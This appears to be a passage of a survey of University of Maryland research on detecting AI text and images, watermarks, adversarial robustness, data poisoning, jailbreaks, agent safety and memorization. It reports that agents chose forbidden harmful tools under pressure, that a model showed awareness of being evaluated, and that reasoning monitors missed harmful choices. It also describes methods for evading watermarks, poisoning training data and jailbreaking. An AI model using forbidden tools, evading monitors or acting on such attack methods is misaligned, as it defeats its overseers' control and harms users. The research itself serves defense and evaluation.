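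Whether AI-generated text can be identified in practice therefore depends on the setting. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the dispute, notes that an investigator can collect many posts from a suspected bot. A teacher usually has only one essay, and a mistake can seriously harm the student.

The pessimistic argument largely doesn't apply to watermarks, because they make machine text differ from human text, which keeps TV high however well the model writes. But Sadasivan and colleagues found that automatic rewording weakened most kinds of detector, including watermark detectors, usually with only a slight loss in the text's quality. They also showed that people could learn enough about a watermark to write text that the detector would wrongly attribute to the model. Chakraborty and colleagues found that rewording hurt detection too,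 but that longer texts still helped.

### Binoculars

Later work from Goldstein's group suggests that machine text was still clearly distinguishable from human writing, at least in 2024. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector that needs neither a watermark nor examples of the model's writing. TRAILS helped fund the work.

Many earlier detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Machine text tends to be more predictable than human text, but an unusual subject can reverse this. If someone asks a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist, the answer will contain very unlikely combinations of words. A detector without access to the request may classify the answer as human-written.

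Binoculars corrects for this by using two closely related models. It first measures how surprising the text is to one of them. It then measures how surprising the second model's predictions are to the first, as both read the same text. This second figure, the cross-perplexity, shows how much surprise to expect from a machine in that context. The score is

B = log perplexity / log cross-perplexity

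A low score means that the words are no more surprising than a machine's choices would be. The capybara passage, which GPT-4 wrote, had unusually high perplexity, but its Binoculars score was 0.73, well below the threshold of about 0.90, so the detector correctly labeled it as machine text.

Binoculars detected more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts in tests on news, creative writing and student essays, with a false positive rate of 0.01%. By the reasoning behind the Sadasivan theorem, the total variation distance (TV) between those texts and human writing must have been at least about 0.9. This result is consistent with the theorem and shows that the models of the time were far from the point where detection becomes hopeless under it.

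The low false positive rate may not hold everywhere. Binoculars scored three of 11 famous texts, including the US Constitution, as machine-written because language models have practically memorized them. In languages that the two models handled poorly, it rarely flagged human writing but missed much of the machine text. It did well on a test of fairness to non-native English speakers, correctly classifying 99.67% of the essays that Hans and colleagues collected. Earlier research had found that commercial detectors wrongly flagged 48% to 76% of a set of such essays. Hans and colleagues did not test Binoculars against people trying to avoid detection.

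### Marking and detecting images

Goldstein's group also developed Tree-Ring, a watermark for images, again with some TRAILS funding (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023, *Tree-Ring Watermarks*). A diffusion model, the kind behind many image generators, starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture emerges. Tree-Ring alters the starting noise, whereas most watermarks alter the finished picture.

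The software applies a Fourier transform, which describes the noise as a combination of waves of different frequencies. It adds a pattern of concentric rings among the low frequencies and converts the result back into noise, from which the model generates a picture as usual. The rings affect details of the scene's layout but leave no visible mark. To check a picture, the model's owner runs the generation process backward to estimate the starting noise, then looks for the rings. The pattern can survive rotation of the picture because the Fourier transform rotates with it, and a ring looks the same after rotation.

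At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in every unaltered picture. Its average detection rate across unaltered pictures and six common changes, such as cropping, blurring and compression, was 69%. The best older method averaged 45%, and two versions of the technique then built into the image generator Stable Diffusion averaged 9% and 26%.

Only someone with access to the model can run the check. This makes the watermark harder to study and attack, but a newspaper or social media company has to rely on the developer to check a picture. Wen and colleagues did not know how many different ring patterns the method could tell apart. According to *Hidden in the Noise* (2024), later research found that the number is low. Tree-Ring is therefore better at showing that a certain model made a picture than at showing which customer asked for it. It also can't show whether the model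 copied the picture from its training data.

Feizi's group was more doubtful about image detection in general. Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, proved that if a watermark changes a picture only slightly, then after a certain kind of reprocessing any detector must either miss many marked pictures or wrongly flag many unmarked ones. Tree-Ring changes pictures more and withstood that treatment, but a different attack defeated it. Saberi and colleagues also made real photographs pass as watermarked, which could let someone blame a company for an offensive picture that its model never made. For detectors that don't rely on watermarks, they found a trade-off between accuracy on ordinary images and resistance to tampering, which gets worse as fake images become more realistic.

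*WAVES* (2024), a benchmark by researchers from Maryland and SAP Labs, tested three watermarks against 26 kinds of alteration and attack and found weaknesses in all three, though not the same ones. It also found Tree-Ring vulnerable to some of the reprocessing that Saberi and colleagues thought it could withstand. This may be partly because *WAVES* counted detections at a false positive rate of 0.1%, whereas Saberi and colleagues used AUROC, which averages over all false positive rates. A detector with a good average can still fail at the low rates that matter when an error means a false accusation. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey of the field, describes *WAVES* as the first comprehensive test of its kind.

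### AI text in newspapers and edited drafts

Detectors are now good enough to estimate how common AI writing is. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) used the commercial detector Pangram to check about 186,000 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram labeled 5.2% as AI-generated and another 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing. The combined share was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Opinion pieces in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* were about six times as likely to be flagged as the same papers' news articles. Of 200 flagged articles the team read, only seven disclosed any use of AI.

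Pangram flagged about 17,000 articles, far more than false positives can explain. An outside study found a false positive rate of 0.08% for the detector, which would produce about 150 wrong flags in a collection this size. The exact share is less certain. In a comparison on 1,000 articles, labels from a second detector, GPTZero, matched 98% of Pangram's "human" labels but only 78% of its "AI" labels, perhaps because the two treat mixed texts differently. Two members of the research team also work for Pangram. Russell and colleagues sensibly warn against using the results to accuse individual journalists, because a detector accurate enough for a survey can still be wrong about a particular person.

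Most readers can't reliably identify AI-generated text themselves. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged written self-descriptions and were right only 50% to 52% of the time. Experience seems to help a great deal, though the evidence comes from a small group. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025) identified five frequent users who were very good at spotting text from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, even after attempts to disguise it. Participants who rarely used such models did badly but felt confident.

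Many texts now have both a human and a machine author. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, a study that TRAILS helped to fund, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to write things like wedding vows and apology letters. The participants wrote some of these alone, and for the others they gave details to OpenAI's o4-mini and edited its draft to sound like themselves. Editing moved the drafts toward each person's own style, but by an automated measure the results remained closer to the model's. Participants still rated their edited drafts as just as true to their style as what they had written alone.

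The automated measure may exaggerate the gap because it compared each person's writing across different tasks. Still, the study suggests that traces of a model can survive honest editing. A detector that finds these traces may correctly flag AI help, but a teacher or editor can't use that result to determine whose ideas the text contains, since people may have supplied the content, as they did in this experiment.

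None of these Maryland studies tested models released in 2026, so their detection rates may not apply to current models. Progress in AI should affect watermark detection less than other detection methods, because watermarks don't depend on a model writing differently from people.

### Use by developers and in law

Some developers mark their models' output. Google, for example, has used its SynthID watermark on images and on text from Gemini. But Sadasivan and colleagues point out that watermarks can prevent misuse only if all the major developers use them, since anyone who wants to avoid a mark can choose a model without one. Open models are even harder to watermark reliably, because people who run them on their own computers can switch the watermark off.

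As adopted in 2024, the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form starting in August 2026. It does not prescribe a particular watermark and requires marks to be robust only as far as is technically feasible. Maryland's tests suggest that a mark can survive everyday edits but often not a determined attacker. Even where the law applies, the absence of a mark is therefore weak evidence that a person made something.

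## How do AI models fail, and which defenses help?

Small changes that remove a picture's watermark can also make an image classifier mislabel the picture. Researchers call an input altered this way an adversarial example. Maryland's work on such failures began with image classifiers and has since moved to language models and to agents, which are models that use tools and act with little supervision.

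### Adversarial training

Adversarial training prepares a model for attacks by attacking it during training. For each batch of pictures, the software looks for the small changes that most increase the model's error, then adjusts the model to label the changed pictures correctly. In symbols, training looks for

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with no pixel changed by more than ε

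where x is a picture, y its correct label, δ the change, θ the model's parameters and L the error. Finding a good δ takes several steps, each about as costly as an ordinary training step. With K steps, training takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation.

In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) removed most of the extra computation that adversarial training requires. Training a model already involves calculating how each parameter affects the error. The same calculation can show how each pixel affects the error with almost no extra computation, so one pass can update both the model and the attack. Because a single pass improves the attack only once, the method trains on each batch m times in a row and goes through the whole dataset 1/m as many times.

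They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photos in 10 categories, allowing each pixel to change by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255:

| Training | Correct on ordinary photos | Correct under attack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0% | 780 |
| Standard adversarial (K = 7) | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 |
| "Free" (m = 8) | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 |

On ImageNet, which has over a million larger photos in 1,000 categories, the best "free" model got 43% right under attacks that changed each pixel by up to 2 steps. Training took less than 50 hours on one workstation with four graphics chips, while an earlier team had used 128. The training lowered accuracy on ordinary photos from 76% to 64%. Under attacks of up to 4 steps, the "free" method scored 32%, compared with 36% for a standard method that took about three and a half times as long.

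Less than a year later, *Fast is better than free* (2020) broke that speed record, reaching similar robustness on CIFAR-10 in 6 minutes instead of 10 hours, and on ImageNet in 12 hours instead of 50. "Free" training is still used, as in *Defense That Attacks* (2025), a study of how robust models can produce more effective attacks. Robustness has improved more slowly than training speed. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) reached about 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, but they used far more computation.

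Furong Huang's group applied a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) trained systems to improve an estimate of their worst-case reward, which removed the need to train a separate attacker.

### Certified defenses

A model's accuracy under attack is a reliable measure only if the test attacks are strong. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020), Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested two defenses against patches, the digital equivalent of a sticker on a road sign. With patches covering 2% of the picture, the defended classifiers got 78% and 56% of pictures right when the attacker did not account for the defense, but 14% and 13% when the attacker did.

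A certified defense instead proves that no attack within a stated limit can change the answer. Chiang and colleagues built the first one for patches. Their software allows each pixel under the patch to have any value from black to white, and calculates the resulting range of values in every layer of the network. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b, where a is between 0 and 1 and b is 0.5, its output is between −0.5 and 1.5. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is still above the highest possible score for every other label, the patch can't change the answer. The software repeats the check for every position of the patch, which for a 5-by-5 patch on a CIFAR-10 photo means 784 positions. The calculated ranges are often wider than necessary, so the software can fail to certify a picture that is safe. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020), which covers parts of the picture instead,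 soon reported significantly better certified accuracy.

Another certified method, randomized smoothing, classifies many copies of a picture with random noise added and returns the most common label. If that label wins by a wide margin, a small change to the picture can't overturn it. Shafahi and colleagues measured 43% accuracy in their own test and noted that an outside team had used smoothing to certify 12% on ImageNet for changes of roughly the same size. The 12% is a guaranteed minimum against any attack of that size, while the 43% could fall under a stronger attack.

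Certificates also get weaker as pictures get larger. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020), from Soheil Feizi's group, proved that this is a limit of the method and that other common kinds of noise do little better. When an attacker may change every pixel, the change that smoothing can certify shrinks with the square root of the number of pixels, so a picture seven times as wide and tall gets about one-seventh of the protection per pixel. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) proposes splitting each picture into two smaller ones to ease the problem.

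### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also tamper with the data a model learns from, which is called data poisoning. Mislabeling pictures is the obvious method, but *Poison Frogs!* (2018), by Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, showed that correctly labeled pictures can do harm too, so checking the labels won't reveal the problem. A network sorts pictures by internal features that don't always match what people see. A photo can look like a frog to people but have features close to those of one particular airplane. When the network learns that this photo shows a frog, it also learns to call the airplane a frog.

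Developers commonly take the shortcut of retraining only the last layer of an existing network. In tests of this method, a single poisoned image caused the error the attacker intended in all 1,099 trials. Overall accuracy barely changed, so an ordinary test would have missed the attack. When the whole network was trained, the attack needed about 50 poisoned images and still often failed.

In *Witches' Brew* (2020), Geiping, Fowl and colleagues overcame much of that difficulty with an attack that worked on networks trained from scratch on ImageNet after slight changes to about 0.1% of the training images. It also worked on a commercial Google service whose model they couldn't inspect. But *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, another Maryland paper from the same year by Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, found that the success rates of poisoning attacks depended heavily on how researchers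 set up their tests, and that many attacks failed under more realistic conditions.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents a certified defense against poisoned training data. It divides the training data into parts, trains a model on each, and has the models vote on the label. An added picture ends up in only one part, so it can change only one vote. Suppose the winning label has 150 votes and the runner-up 90. Each poisoned picture can reduce the lead of 60 by at most two, so 29 of them can't change the result. The defense certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added pictures on a simple set of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. Each model is trained on only a fraction of the data, which lowers accuracy on harder tasks.

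Nine pictures offer little protection, and newer evidence suggests that large datasets don't offer much either. Souly and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden fault in language models of very different sizes, even though the larger models trained on far more clean text. The fault only made the models produce gibberish, and it is less clear whether so few documents could cause more dangerous behavior.

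### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. In 2023 an outside team automated the search for jailbreaks and succeeded in up to 84% of attempts against GPT-3.5, according to *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023). Tom Goldstein's group responded by testing three familiar defenses on open models (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*).

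The first defense was a filter that blocks prompts with high perplexity. It caught all the automated attacks, which contained strings of gibberish, but also blocked about one in 10 ordinary prompts.

When a second model paraphrased each prompt before the first one answered, the attack's success rate fell from 79% to 5% on the model Vicuna and from 96% to 33% on Guanaco. The two models complied with harmful requests about as often without any attack, so paraphrasing removed nearly all of the attack's effect. It also made answers to ordinary users noticeably worse, because rewriting can lose details of the request.

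Adversarial training helped least of the three defenses, although it is the most successful of them for images. Finding a good attack on text takes so much computation that the group couldn't create new ones throughout training. The group trained the model on harmful prompts written by people instead, and it remained vulnerable to the automated attack.

Within months of the perplexity filter's success, two teams, one of which included Huang, had developed attacks that read like natural text and got past such filters. Automated prompt search also has harmless uses. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, used it to find wordings that make an image generator produce a desired subject or style.

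Kumar and colleagues, including Feizi, offered a certified alternative. Their procedure removes tokens from the end of a prompt one at a time, up to 20, and runs a safety filter on every shortened version. If an attacker has added 20 tokens or fewer to the end of a harmful request, one of those versions is the original request. So if the filter recognizes the original request as harmful, the added tokens can't get it past the procedure. One version of the procedure certifiably caught 92% of harmful prompts and let through 97% of safe ones.

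That guarantee doesn't cover a harmful request that someone has completely reworded, or one that the filter would have missed anyway. The number of checks also grows with the length of the added text, in proportion if the text comes at the end of the prompt, but exponentially if its tokens could be scattered throughout.

Defenses without guarantees have done poorly in later tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defenses, most of them more than 90% of the time, by adapting the attack to each one. In Meta's April 2026 *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, an automated attacker that adapted over several turns succeeded 32% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, 38% against GPT-5.4, 45% against Meta's own Muse Spark, and 82% against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

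Feizi and Huang are now working with Andrew Wilson of New York University on guarantees for language models. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the US military, is supporting them with $1.8 million. Feizi told TRAILS that the goal is "a certifiable safety net that high-stakes applications can rely on".

### Agents

A model that browses the web can do more damage than one that only writes, and it may also refuse harmful requests less often. In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave the same harmful requests to GPT-4o as a plain chatbot and as a web agent. The chatbot refused all of them. The agent failed to refuse 46.7% of the time and completed the harmful task 33.3% of the time. The university's *UMD Researchers Investigate Security Threats to Web AI Agents* reported the first figure as a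 "47% success rate", which overstates how much harm the agent carried out.

The test was small, with 10 requests and three attempts at each, mostly on mock websites. Its most useful part is the search for causes. Three features of the agent's design seemed to make refusal less likely: where the software places the user's goal in the model's instructions, how the agent chooses one action at a time, and the large amount of web content and past actions it has to process. Developers can change these features without retraining the model.

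Agents have since become harder to misuse, though unevenly. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents, Meta measured compliance rates of 8% for Claude Opus 4.6, 10% for GPT-5.4, 22% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 26% for Muse Spark. AI browsers bring further risks. Ordinary browsers keep each website's information separate, so an unsafe page in one tab can't read a bank account in the next. A University of Washington study of seven AI browsers found that they differed in how they interacted with this rule.

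In those tests a person asked for something harmful, but *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tested whether agents would choose a harmful method for a legitimate task. Huang and her doctoral student Shayan Shabihi developed the benchmark with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, and other partners. Each agent gets a task and two simulated tools. The safe tool always returns an error, and the forbidden one comes with a warning about the damage it would do. Up to 12 messages then increase the pressure on the agent, for example with a closer deadline or shrinking resources.

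Across the models tested, agents used the forbidden tool in 46.9% of scenarios on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, at 79.0%. OpenAI's o3 used the tool in only about 2% of scenarios without pressure. When asked, models described the harmful tools as unsafe more than 99% of the time. When a harmful tool had a harmless-sounding name but the same warning, o4-mini's rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, which suggests that its caution depended partly on alarming words.

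These rates don't predict how often agents misbehave in ordinary work, where the safe tool usually works. A scenario also counts as a failure if the agent picks the harmful tool even once, and scenarios can last up to 156 turns. But using the forbidden tool was still a failure, because the agent could always give up without doing harm.

TRAILS's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New Multimodal AI Model* presented Meta's use of the benchmark as a sign that academic research is shaping how companies test their models. Scale AI ran the test for Meta, whose Muse Spark model chose the harmful tool in 24.5% of scenarios. GPT-5.2 had scored 34.3% and Gemini 3 Pro 52.9%, but Meta had no scores for the newer models it used as its main comparison. Meta reported the result in a chapter on general behavior, outside the catastrophic-risk assessment that its release decision depended on. The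 benchmark therefore informed Meta's view of the model, but there is no sign that a bad score would have stopped the release.

Muse Spark's score may also overstate how safe the model is. The testing company Apollo Research found that Muse Spark showed signs of recognizing evaluations more often than any other model the company had tested, although such signs appeared in fewer than 4% of the PropensityBench examples. Monitoring the model's written reasoning also missed 25% of its harmful choices. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD's Sarah Wiegreffe Receives Grant to Stress-Test the Future of AI Transparency*, Wiegreffe is using $270,000 from Coefficient Giving to study whether people will still be able to inspect such reasoning in future models.

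Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds Huang's research on evasive behavior. Her one-year project tests whether a model's refusal still holds when the wording, language or setting changes. TRAILS reported that her team has seen models refuse a request and then supply most of the answer anyway, but it did not say how often. The team plans to produce a set of tests in several languages, along with methods for detecting such lapses.

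Explaining the inconsistencies will be the hard part. A model that refuses in English but complies in another language may be hiding its goals, or it may simply have had less safety training in that language. Huang says that many lapses show gaps in evaluation as much as faults in the models. To identify deception, her tests will have to find inconsistencies that depend on whether the model thinks someone is watching.

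### Copying training data

Models can also reproduce images from their training data. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022), Somepalli, Singla and colleagues generated pictures with Stable Diffusion and compared them with 12 million of its training images. About 1.9% of the generated pictures closely matched a training image, sometimes only in one object or the background. The true rate was probably higher, because the model had trained on about two billion images. Their follow-up, *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023), found that captions contribute to copying, as do repeated images. A very specific caption can lead the model to reproduce a particular training image, and varying the captions during training reduced copying.

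Some artists want their style removed from a finished model, but retraining is too expensive to do routinely. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found a small part of Stable Diffusion that they could edit in under a second to remove a style or update a fact.

*Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024), from Goldstein's group, describes a way to keep language models from memorizing their training text. A language model normally learns by predicting every token in that text. With the "goldfish loss", training ignores the model's predictions for some tokens, such as one in four. The model never learns those tokens from that passage, so it has to guess them when reproducing it. Even if it guessed each one correctly 90% of the time, its chance of getting all 50 right in a 200-token passage would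 be about 0.5%.

The goldfish loss has to skip the same tokens every time a passage appears, or the model would eventually learn the whole passage. It uses the preceding tokens to decide which ones to skip. In a deliberately extreme test, a model with seven billion parameters trained 100 times on the same 100 Wikipedia articles. It memorized 84 of them word for word with ordinary training and none with the goldfish loss.

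Because the goldfish loss skips tokens, a model learns less from the same amount of text, although its scores on standard benchmarks were similar. There is also no proof that the method prevents memorization. Slightly different versions of a passage online can have different tokens skipped, and someone who tries many continuations may be able to fill in the gaps. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich nevertheless used a version of the method on a large scale to train their open model Apertus, released in 2025.

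Private data can also leak during training. In federated learning, phones or hospitals keep their data and send only model updates to a central server. *Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) showed that a dishonest server could still recover exact copies of users' data, even after many users' updates were combined.

### Mistakes without an attacker

AI models often fail even when no one is attacking them. One cause is reliance on spurious features, which are clues that usually accompany the right answer but aren't part of it, such as the water behind a boat. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) combined automated analysis with human judgments to find these clues and mark them in images, so that developers can measure how much a classifier relies on them.

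*HallusionBench* (2023), by Guan, Liu and colleagues, tested whether models that read images answer from the picture or from assumptions learned in training. The best model of the time, GPT-4V, got both answers right in only 31% of question pairs. Jordan Boyd-Graber's group had trivia experts write questions while watching a computer's guesses (Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019, *Trick Me If You Can*). The experts produced more than 1,200 questions that people could answer but the leading systems of 2019 could not.

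### RELAI

Feizi has also founded a company, RELAI, that sells software for making AI agents more reliable. Developers use it to test an agent in simulated situations, score its behavior and improve its design. *Maestro* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2025) describes the part of the software that makes these improvements. Most such tools only rewrite an agent's prompts, but Maestro can also change the agent's structure, for example by adding a step that checks an answer. It bases its changes on written feedback about failed attempts.

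The product, Maestro, has the same aim as Feizi's university research on reliability, but its method is closer to outside work on automatic prompt improvement. It doesn't offer the kind of guarantee that his certified defenses do. On two public benchmarks, one for following instructions and one for answering questions from several documents, it beat two rival tools, MIPROv2 by an average of 12% and GEPA by an average of 4.9%.

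Those results come from RELAI's own team. Other researchers can rerun the benchmarks, but a better average score wouldn't show that a customer's agent makes fewer serious mistakes or resists attack. An independent test of customers' agents before and after the customers used the software, on tasks RELAI had not seen, would be stronger evidence.
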